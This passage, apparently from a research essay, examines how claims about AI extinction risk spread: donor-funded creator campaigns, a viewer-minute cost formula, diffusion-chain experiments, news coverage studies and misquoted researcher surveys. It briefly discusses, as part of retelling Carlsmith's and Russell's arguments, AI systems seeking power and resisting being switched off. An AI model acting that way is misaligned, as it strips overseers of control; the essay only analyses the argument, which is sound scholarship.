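Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered the critics in October 2026 with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders held these views before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

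For the first point he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also points to Hinton, Bengio and a list of people who left AI companies, some at great cost. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Pearl (2026) reports in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, so he would gain nothing if his warning raised the company's value.

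Alexander makes two mistakes about Hinton and Bengio. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years and left only in the month his warning became famous. He also says Bengio regretted his life's work, but it was Hinton who told the New York Times that part of him regretted his. These mistakes do not affect the main argument, since Hinton left Google before he gave most of his interviews and Bengio had spent his career at a university.

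The evidence about company leaders is stronger. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he joined Yudkowsky and others in a discussion, recorded in 62 pages, about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared a race in which companies would neglect safety. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI was founded that December, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It is very hard to believe that either man invented the danger to sell a product that did not yet exist.

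Alexander therefore has a good answer to the claim that companies made the argument up, but much less of an answer to Serazio, who never claimed that. An executive can hold a belief for ten years and still find it useful when he needs investors. The executives' position also helped the warning spread, whatever their motives. The headline on Roose's report of the extinction statement attributed the warning to "industry leaders", although the signatories included hundreds of academics. A company that stood to gain could have influenced the public simply by having its chief executive sign a statement that somebody else had written.

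Alexander's evidence does little to rebut the claim about donors. Amodei's discussion in 2013 was about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's donor-funded organisation. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, the companies did not invent the argument, but their founders got it from specialists who lived partly on donations, which is roughly what Weiss-Blatt says happened. The survey is independent of the companies but not of donors, because AI Impacts, the group that ran it, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. However, a donor who funds a survey cannot choose the answers of 1,580 researchers, and Hinton did not need a grant from anyone.

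### Paying creators

Donor-funded groups began to pay for the public's attention on a large scale only in 2025. They hired people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes several arrangements:

- The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced video-makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they published in that time was about AI's effects on society.
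- The Future of Life Institute funded 30 projects through a media programme that it started in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.
- ControlAI, whose own channel attracted few viewers, sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, that got 1.8 million views, in addition to the paid collaboration that got 1.6 million.

Less of the paid content was about extinction than this list might suggest. Frame's 60% could include videos on automation at work, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly discussed AI and jobs. According to Huxiu, the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026, with advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Its two main advertisements showed farmers, carpenters and young parents, with almost no technology, and ended with the thought that the most important intelligence is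 human. A public relations firm recruited teachers, veterans and construction workers to make videos for the campaign. It set no minimum number of followers and offered payment within 10 to 15 working days. Donors concerned about extinction had apparently accepted that warnings about family and work were more persuasive.

In other cases the sponsor had more control over the script. *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a post by the animation channel Rational Animations, says that one of the channel's writers worked on the script with ControlAI's founder and that ControlAI gave extensive feedback on successive drafts. People who read the post can discount the video for ControlAI's involvement.

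Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large following on YouTube, described a less open offer in a video on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organisation that would not name its funder offered her a high fee to say that AI was about to destroy humanity. The prewritten script specified which papers to cite and how much fear to show, and left her little room for changes. She refused, and said creators were also receiving money to promote optimism about AI and that most such deals are never disclosed.

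Nobody has publicly identified the organisation. In *Everybody Who Isn't “Viewers Like You”*, a post on a physics blog, 4gravitons (2026) assumes that the offer came from effective altruists and argues that it would have been perfectly reasonable for a different kind of channel. Foundations and companies have paid for educational television for decades, and nobody minds because the presenters are teaching settled material. Hossenfelder's viewers come for her own judgement of disputed claims, which loses its value if somebody else has written it. Existential risk from AI is highly disputed, so the comparison with educational television seems too favourable to the sponsors even when the presenter is a teacher.

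Opponents of AI safety rules also pay creators. Huxiu cites Wired's finding that a group called Build American AI offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video to tell viewers that such rules would make the United States lose the technology race. The money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC that reports more than $140 million in donations and pledges and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though OpenAI says the company itself has given nothing. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI regulation. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to restrict exports of AI chips to China, though the similar wording does not prove that anyone paid for them.

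On these figures, Leading the Future had raised more than 17 times the budget of Protect What's Human. Yet Americans did not become more relaxed about AI in 2026, which counts against a simple theory in which money determines opinion.

Much of this activity falls into a gap in American disclosure rules. The Federal Trade Commission requires people who are paid to endorse a product to say so clearly. The Federal Election Commission requires disclaimers on many paid political advertisements online, but it has declined to make influencers reveal in their posts that a campaign has paid them. A video about AI policy that sells no product and names no candidate may fall under neither set of rules. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, but it relies largely on their honesty. Viewers therefore often cannot tell whether three creators with the same warning reached it separately or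 received it from the same sponsor. This could easily mislead people who believe a claim only after hearing it from several sources.

### What a dollar buys

Two members of the effective altruism movement tried to measure what donors were getting for this money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*, compared YouTube channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

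Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa is the value of the audience, where a person chosen at random from the world's population scores 1 and an audience of only the American president might score a billion. Qf rates how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the donor most wants to spread.

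Miles's channel is the easiest to work through because his Qf is 1 by definition. Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes, assuming that people watch a third of each video. They gave his audience a score of 12 and his message the maximum of 1, for a total of about 379 million quality-adjusted minutes. They estimated the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which works out to about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

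Miles replied that his own channel had 46.4 million viewer minutes, and that his appearances on another channel, Computerphile, brought the total to about 143.7 million. He had received only about $300,000 in grants. Other commenters thought that his audience score was too high compared with Rational Animations, which had received a 4. The result depends heavily on whose figures one uses:

| Inputs for Robert Miles | Viewer minutes | Audience score | Cost | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
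|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 31.6 million | 12 | $1 million | 379 |
| Lower audience score | 31.6 million | 4 | $1 million | 126 |
| Miles's viewing figures | 143.7 million | 12 | $1 million | 1,724 |
| Miles's viewing figures and grants | 143.7 million | 12 | $300,000 | about 5,750 |

The highest result is about 45 times the lowest, partly because of error and partly because of a disagreement over what to count. Chen pointed out that the $1 million included the value of Miles's years of unpaid work, whereas the $300,000 covers only what donors gave him, some of which he spent on other projects.

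The audience score is the formula's least reliable input. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and everyone mentioned Miles. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had found nearly all of the people he asked at a shared workspace and a regular social event in San Francisco, so the result is not surprising. He also said that he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. That preference may make sense for recruiting researchers, but it makes the formula a poor guide to public opinion, which also includes the developer's views.

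Michael Dickens, one of the commenters, objected to counting minutes because the first minute on a new subject probably changes a viewer more than the hundredth. He counted views per dollar instead, which put Michaël Trazzi's short TikTok clips first with 217, compared with 7 for Miles. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone changes career because of a clip under a minute long. Trazzi complained that the first estimate of his TikTok viewing time was ten times too low and that his costs were overstated. By his calculation, correcting both raised his score from 18 to 389, but Abramovitch defended the cost figure.

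The formula doesn't account for whether anyone changed their mind. A viewer who watches to the end to mock the video counts as much as one who is convinced by it or one who already agreed. Trazzi suggested counting actions instead, and cited a video by the channel Siliconversations that led to about 2,000 emails to politicians from 80,000 views. That 2.5% rate is high, but the people who sent emails may already have been worried before they watched.

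### From reach to belief

A paid messenger may not even believe the message. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the other views seriously. The episode's 1.8 million views are good evidence that ControlAI wanted to reach the public and did, but no evidence that viewers became more worried than Green was.

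Other evidence suggests that years of funding had a limited effect on the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The funders might reply that people would have been even less concerned without their money, and a single ranking can't show whether that is true.

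The founder of another campaign group, the Existential Risk Observatory, came closer to measuring persuasion. In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's post, he reported surveys in which 22% of participants changed their minds about the risk after seeing an article or video, and did not change back. He estimated that the group had converted about 1.8 million people by applying the survey results to its audience. He took the audience size mostly from newspaper circulation figures, which he admitted might be too high. Unlike ordinary readers, the survey participants had also been asked to concentrate.

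Paid creators cannot explain how the ideas spread in 2023, because the main campaigns began in 2025. Reaching a large audience also does not seem to require money. Coxon's first post had about 50 times as many views as ControlAI's two sponsored videos together, though X can count a view when a user just scrolls past a post. One of the most successful videos about AI risk reached ten million views only after its maker put the word "murder" in the title, which cost nothing.

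Pollsters could use the Protect What's Human campaign to measure how money affects opinion. Its first round of advertising was concentrated in five states, so they could compare changes in opinion there with changes in similar states where people saw few of the advertisements. The comparison would need care, since the institute chose states where it thought the politics mattered, and people everywhere could see the creators' videos online. The advertisements were about work and family, so a large effect would show that donors can buy support for regulating AI, but not whether they can persuade people that AI might cause human extinction.

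## What each retelling removes and adds

Donors who feared extinction ended up paying for advertisements about farmers and carpenters that contained none of the specialists' argument. Few retellings in 2023 changed the argument that much, but all of them changed something. The three explanations for its spread imply different changes. If trusted interpreters spread the argument, their versions should reflect their own judgement of it. If people were ready to believe it anyway, the retellings should have moved closer to what they already feared. If paid messages spread it, those messages should have changed to suit the funders.

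Fidelity is how much of the original claim, including its conditions and degree of certainty, a retelling keeps. Simplification leaves out parts of the claim, while distortion changes it into one that its source never made. It is easy to distort a claim by accident when simplifying it.

### Experiments on retelling

Psychologists study retelling with diffusion chains, which work like the game of telephone. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used the topic of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial chemical unfamiliar to the participants. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people.

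The facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the next conversation and three, all distorted, reached the last. Later people in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

Alarming statements survived retelling better than reassuring ones. The researchers fitted curves to the number of each at every position in the chain, and by the tenth person those curves leave about 24% of the alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones. Most speakers made the message more alarming, but some made it less so, and the direction depended partly on the speaker's own opinion (a correlation of 0.25).

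Listeners' opinions moved a little under half of the way towards the message they heard. That estimate is probably too high. Moussaïd and colleagues compared each listener's change of opinion with the gap between the message and the listener's first answer, so a first answer that was too low by chance would inflate both numbers. For that first answer, the researchers had asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead of triclosan, because the participants did not know that chemical.

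The participants began on the worried side, at about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. In computer simulations based on the experiment, a neutral message became alarming as it passed through a worried population and reassuring as it passed through a calm one. This supports two of the explanations. Speakers influenced listeners, as the trusted-intermediaries view requires, but they also pulled the message towards opinions people already held. In January 2023, 55% of Americans said they were worried about a threat to human existence, so one would expect the warnings issued that spring to become more alarming as people repeated them.

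In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether messages about frightening subjects change more than others. They put 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, into 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. Of the statements in the messages that were either positive or negative, 74% were negative in the nuclear energy chains and 65% in the food additive chains. Only the messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative along the chain.

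After the fifth person, each chain split in two. In one branch, the sixth person saw only the fifth person's message, and in the other, the sixth person also read the original articles. Reading the articles cut the rate of distortion from 61% to 20%, but it did not make the nuclear messages significantly less negative. Jagiello and Hills concluded that balanced information could not undo the bias. But each branch had only seven nuclear messages, so they could easily have missed a real improvement.

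Retellings of the study also left things out and added others. A press release from the University of Warwick (2018) warned that sharing takes information further from the facts and makes it harder to correct. It did not mention the people who went back to the articles and distorted about a third as much. Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* attributed much the same claim to Thomas Hills himself. It added an example in which news of a possible Ebola outbreak turns into "We're all going to die!", although the experiment was about nuclear energy and food additives.

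Reassurances sometimes spread faster than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players could signal to their neighbours that they were safe or in danger. The safe signals spread faster, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further in the first round but warnings spread further in later ones. Players in these games chose between fixed signals and could not reword them, which may be why the results differ from those of the chains.

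Political news loses content too. Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, had some people write messages about a news article, then randomly assigned a nationally representative American sample to read either the article or one of the messages. People who read a message learned significantly less, unless it came from someone knowledgeable who shared their politics. In that case, they learned the same facts as the article's readers but formed different opinions. A good opinion leader closely resembles such a sender, so this is some of the better evidence that a trusted interpreter can pass on facts accurately and still change what people conclude from them. Carlson's later book, also called *Through the Grapevine*, adds that retold news is more likely to urge people to act.

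Exaggeration can also start in a university's press release. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the health research they described and with 668 news stories that followed. About 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the research paper did, and about a third presented a correlation as a cause. When a release exaggerated what an animal study meant for humans, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when the release did not. A striking result may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate, so the comparison doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. But it suggests that journalists are not to blame for every distortion.

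### One sentence through six formats

The first row of the table below paraphrases the fourth of Carlsmith's six premises. The other five rows are invented to illustrate the kinds of changes found in real retellings.

| Format | Wording | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | If such systems are feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build, there is a 65% chance that by 2070 released systems will seek power in ways that together cause over a trillion dollars of damage. | | |
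| Newsletter | A careful report gives a 65% chance that AI systems will seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. I'd go higher. | All three conditions | The writer's own estimate |
| Podcast | It doesn't hate you. Whatever it wants, it needs money and computers to get it, and it can't get it if you switch it off. | The probability, the date and the damage | The reason for seeking power |
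| Headline | AI "will fight to stop us switching it off", scientist warns | The reason and all doubt | A fight and an authority |
| Short video | This AI won't let you turn it off. And it knows where you live. | The scientist | A threat to the viewer |
| Politician's remark | Experts tell me we have a few years to get these machines under control, and this government will act. | What the machines might do | A deadline and a rescuer |

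The newsletter sentence contains a large numerical error, although it looks the most faithful of the five. Carlsmith's 65% applies only if the three earlier premises are true, and he gave those 65%, 80% and 40%. Multiplying all four figures gives about 14%. By omitting that condition, the writer has made the risk look nearly five times larger.

Newsletter writers keep subscribers partly by having opinions, so they tend to add their own estimates, as Alexander did when he put the chance of catastrophe at about a third. They can also link to the original, and the rereading experiment suggests that readers who follow the link will get the facts right, even if the writer's tone stays with them.

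A podcast guest has an hour or more to fill, and listeners cannot look back at a list of premises, so guests tend to replace numbers and conditions with stories. But they also have time to explain why a machine might seek power, so a podcast can restore reasoning that a newsletter, or even a single sentence of a paper, leaves out. Opposing views are usually represented less well, because a lone guest has to describe them himself, although Patel spent much of his four hours with Yudkowsky raising objections.

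Headline writers have about ten words to catch someone who is scrolling past. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was that the AI industry would cause significant harm to the world. The Telegraph turned this worst case into a threat in a headline that began "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss" (quoted in Roe and Perkins, 2023, *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*).

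Makers of short videos have only a few seconds before viewers swipe away, so they describe the danger in the present tense and as a threat to the viewer. The popular video with "murder" in its title relied on the same appeal.

Politicians have to say what they will do about a danger, and a date makes action sound necessary. In June 2023, an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Many newspapers reported the remark, and it also appeared in a cartoon about two men in a pub (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*).

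Carlsmith's argument has no villain, because the AI systems he describes seek power only as a means to some other goal. Retellings added villains, including the machine itself and the companies that Coxon accused of gambling with people's lives. Specialists also supplied some of the frightening images. In the British press coverage that Nerlich surveyed, Bostrom compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". Some tabloids referred to a Cambridge research centre on existential risk as the centre for Terminator studies.

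Real retellings seldom went through all these formats in order. Yudkowsky explained the argument on the podcasts himself, so his listeners heard it directly from a specialist and missed less of it than the losses in a ten-person chain would suggest. Those losses are a better guide to what happened when a listener later described the episode to a friend.

### What the news contained

Few news articles about AI mentioned existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 7.24% mentioned existential risk, which is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the whole sample. About half of the articles on harm covered risks to society, such as job losses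 and political deception, and a third covered legal problems, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

The figure for spring 2023 was probably higher, since an average over almost three years hides any peak. The researchers could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they selected, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared. In a test, the model put about 15% of the harms into a plainly wrong category, and such errors matter more for a small category than for a large one. Even if the share were several times higher, most AI news would still have been about something else.

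Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and put 37% under "impending danger", their largest category. This does not contradict the previous point, because the category covers alarm in general. It included a headline about Musk's warning of "annihilation", but also "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", so citing the 37% as the share of headlines about extinction would misrepresent it. Another 26% explained what the technology was or announced new features, and 13% described benefits. The alarm was not confined to tabloids. The category included 47% of headlines in the Times and 29% in the Daily Mail, although the sample had only about 30 headlines from the Daily Mail.

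*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software labelled the situations described in each sentence about AI, and the share involving a warning tripled. Two people then read 400 sentences that the software had linked to danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

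Much of that increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud. The other main source was vague references to AI's dangers, which roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This broadly matches the diffusion chains, in which the alarm outlasted the reasons for it. However, the readers judged each sentence separately, and a reporter may mention "the risks of AI" in one sentence and explain them in the next.

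Both papers also contain inaccurate summaries of their own findings. Ryazanov and colleagues wrote in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but their article counts rose a little over sixfold. Roe and Perkins counted five times as many headlines in May as in January, but in their conclusion they called this a threefold increase.

Editors also seem to have chosen different dangers for different readers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared articles on AI harms in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 25% of the Israeli articles and 45% of the South African ones. Extinction was counted under the broader category of failures and limitations of AI systems, which appeared in 20% of the American articles. Within that category, left-leaning American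 outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction and loss of control. The 27-country study found a smaller difference in the same direction, with existential risk in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harm and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles. The two studies used the same news database for the same period, so they do not independently confirm each other.

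Critics often accuse the press of hyping AI. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. They found it more critical than that accusation implies, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers. Critical coverage can still misrepresent the case for existential risk, so the finding is better evidence against the charge that the press promotes AI than against the charge that it is alarmist.

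Magalhães objects instead that journalists presented AI as inevitable and so served the interests of big technology companies. Presenting it this way also makes the retelling less accurate. Carlsmith's second premise is that people will have strong incentives to build dangerous systems, and he gave it a probability of 80%. A reporter who treats such systems as unavoidable turns that premise into a certainty and leaves out the possibility that people will choose not to build them.

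### The dispute over plain words

People who publicise the risk say that specialist language reaches nobody. The Future of Humanity Institute and Hendrycks both saw reasons to say "extinction" instead of "existential". Nerlich, who writes about the language of science, unintentionally provides evidence for their view. When she began her survey of the press in June 2023, she had heard of "alignment" only in connection with car tyres. Specialists use the word to mean giving AI the goals its makers intend.

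Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, give another reason to keep things simple. From 57 interviews with AI professionals and a large collection of news and social media posts, they conclude that people make sense of AI through ready-made frames, such as whether to speed it up or slow it down, which makes nuanced positions hard to promote. If they are right, a careful speaker who puts the risk at 5% and attaches four conditions may be seen simply as someone who wants to slow AI down.

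Critics reply that the plain version leaves out the reasoning. A reader of Carlsmith's report can decide that 40% is too high for one premise and lower the overall probability. Someone who hears only that AI could cause extinction has no premises to check and can only decide whether to trust the speaker. Roe and Perkins add that sensational headlines may cause needless fear, but they studied headlines, not readers' reactions.

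The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the communicators object to difficult words and the critics object to missing reasons. Reasons can sometimes be given in simple words. Stuart Russell explains why a machine would resist being switched off by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". That line keeps the mechanism of instrumental convergence and is short enough for a headline. Conditions and probabilities are much harder to keep, because they take up space even in simple words.

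An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would randomly assign several thousand people to read Carlsmith's own summary, a version in everyday words that kept his reasons and conditions, a one-line warning, or an article on another subject. Participants would have to be free to stop reading, because the communicators' main prediction is that most people would abandon Carlsmith's summary. Those who kept reading would explain the argument to someone new, who would explain it to a third person. A month later, everyone would estimate the risk and say what would have to happen for it to come true. Then they would read a reassuring article and answer again.

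If the communicators are right, the one-line warning would give the most people a roughly correct idea of the claim, including people who heard it third-hand. If the critics are right, readers of the warning would be worried but unable to say why, and they would be the most easily swayed by the reassuring article. The everyday version might also keep nearly as many readers as the warning and teach them nearly as much as the summary, which would leave the two sides with little to disagree about.

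## Four claims traced from source to public

Four claims about dangerous AI reached very large audiences between 2023 and 2025, and each changed as it spread. Published retellings show how claims change less precisely than an experiment would, but anyone can compare them with their sources. This section covers these four because they were retold with errors, so they can show what kinds of error happen but not how often.

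### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them incomplete, a response rate of 17%. It asked about catastrophe in three ways:

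| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |

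The third question became the famous one, but its median is inconsistent with the second's. Extinction through losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that the difference arose by chance, since different people answered the two questions, or because a specific story seems more believable than a general one.

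AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which announced the survey results in August 2022, reported a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 10% in Ezra Klein's column came from the third question, and he correctly called it a median. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin turned the 10% into a slogan.

Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, and had warned about social media in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), Harris recalls that people inside AI companies called them both in January 2023. They turned what they heard into a slide talk and, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), presented it to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The recorded version comes from a private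 gathering of technologists and decision-makers on 9 March, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*. Harris and Raskin were therefore intermediaries speaking first mainly to other intermediaries.

According to a transcript from The Singju Post, the audience heard twice in a row that half of AI researchers put the odds of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. This followed a remark that the figure came as a surprise. The talk mentioned only extinction, leaving out the survey question's other outcome, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It also presented the answers of half of the 162 people who responded to that question as the view of half of all AI researchers.

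Harris and Raskin then added a comparison, asking the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone on board. Aircraft engineers know the plane they have built, whereas the survey's respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist. The comparison also leaves out the 25% of respondents who put the chance at zero on the first question.

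Two retellings that month changed the claim in different directions. Lester Holt of NBC interviewed both men and, according to the transcript in *Video Link*, said that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This was accurate for the first question, to which 48% gave such an answer. Raskin then immediately returned to the aeroplane comparison.

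On 24 March, Harris and Raskin published a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They restored the missing words about disempowerment, but attributed the result to half of "over 700 top academics" and researchers at leading AI companies. A reader would have pictured at least 350 people. Sundin put the number at 81 in a May 2023 article, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. AI Impacts had also chosen whom to survey based on their conference papers, regardless of employer.

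Critics had responded quickly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell published a fact-check and remained unconvinced by the survey. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt objected that the talk presented AI as a monster, much as the documentary had done with social media algorithms.

Some of this criticism went too far. Only 162 people answered the question because AI Impacts gave it to a random part of the sample, which made the group small but not skewed. Chance alone gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. In October 2023, AI Impacts put the same question to another 661 researchers. The median was again 10%, and 51% answered 10% or higher. The title of Sundin's article is therefore at least as misleading as the claim it criticizes.

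A better objection is that people worried about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the objection, but it does not show that the respondents know the answer.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's wording, arguing that asking about extinction promotes the idea. Some evidence suggests that wording matters a great deal. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their 5% is still better read as a rough judgement than as a measurement.

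The Center for Humane Technology's page for the talk still has the claim at the top of its list of takeaways, with no note about the corrections. By May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine press articles from that year that cited its survey, five of them in the New York Times. A regular Times reader could have seen the same survey cited five times and mistaken it for five separate pieces of evidence.

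### One set of answers, many headlines

The survey of October 2023 was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Of these, 2,704 answered the first question, about the long-run effect of human-level AI. All of the following statements about their answers are true:

- The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 5%.
- The mean answer was 9%.
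- 38% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.
- One in ten put it at 25% or more.
- 42% put it below 5%.
- 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

The figures differ because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers estimate the risk at 0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%. Their median is 5% and their mean 16.2%, and four gave at least 10%. Real answers to the second question in 2023 looked much like this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 researchers who answered it.

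If the gloomiest of the ten says 10% instead of 78%, the mean falls to 9.4% and the other two figures stay the same. If the two people who said 5% round up to 10%, the median doubles and the share giving at least 10% jumps from 40% to 60%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so small changes of mind can greatly change a headline based on a 10% cut-off.

A median of 10% also means both that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more and that at least half gave 10% or less. Harris and Raskin used the first description. An AI company could have cited the same survey, used the second, and sounded reassuring.

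The figure also depends on which question is quoted. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, while the share on the question about losing control stayed at about half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey, gives a range of 38% to 51%, depending on the question. When someone quotes only one end of that range, the audience can't tell that another question produced a different figure.

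AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of its kind at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. Alexander, who used the survey in his reply to the critics, reports that over half of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He does not say which question produced the first figure. In 2023 the equivalent share ranged from 41% to 51% depending on the question, so "over half" could be a substantial rise or hardly any change.

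Some reports of these surveys made researchers seem less worried than they were. In 2023, IFLScience reported 5% as the mean answer, when it was the median and the mean was three times higher. A larger error followed a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Three per cent named existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) treated them as the only researchers who worried about it at all.

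Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. By the same reasoning, about nine in ten AI researchers would not worry about people using AI for harm. The survey team shared the blame with the website, because the team had answered the question in its own headline with "Our survey suggests not".

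TIME (2024) reported the result accurately in a sentence no longer than the slogan. It wrote that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", which keeps both the threshold and the alternative to extinction.

### "Bomb the data centres"

On 29 March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time that the pause letter's demands were too modest. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would agree to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lower the cap over the years, and track every specialised chip sold.

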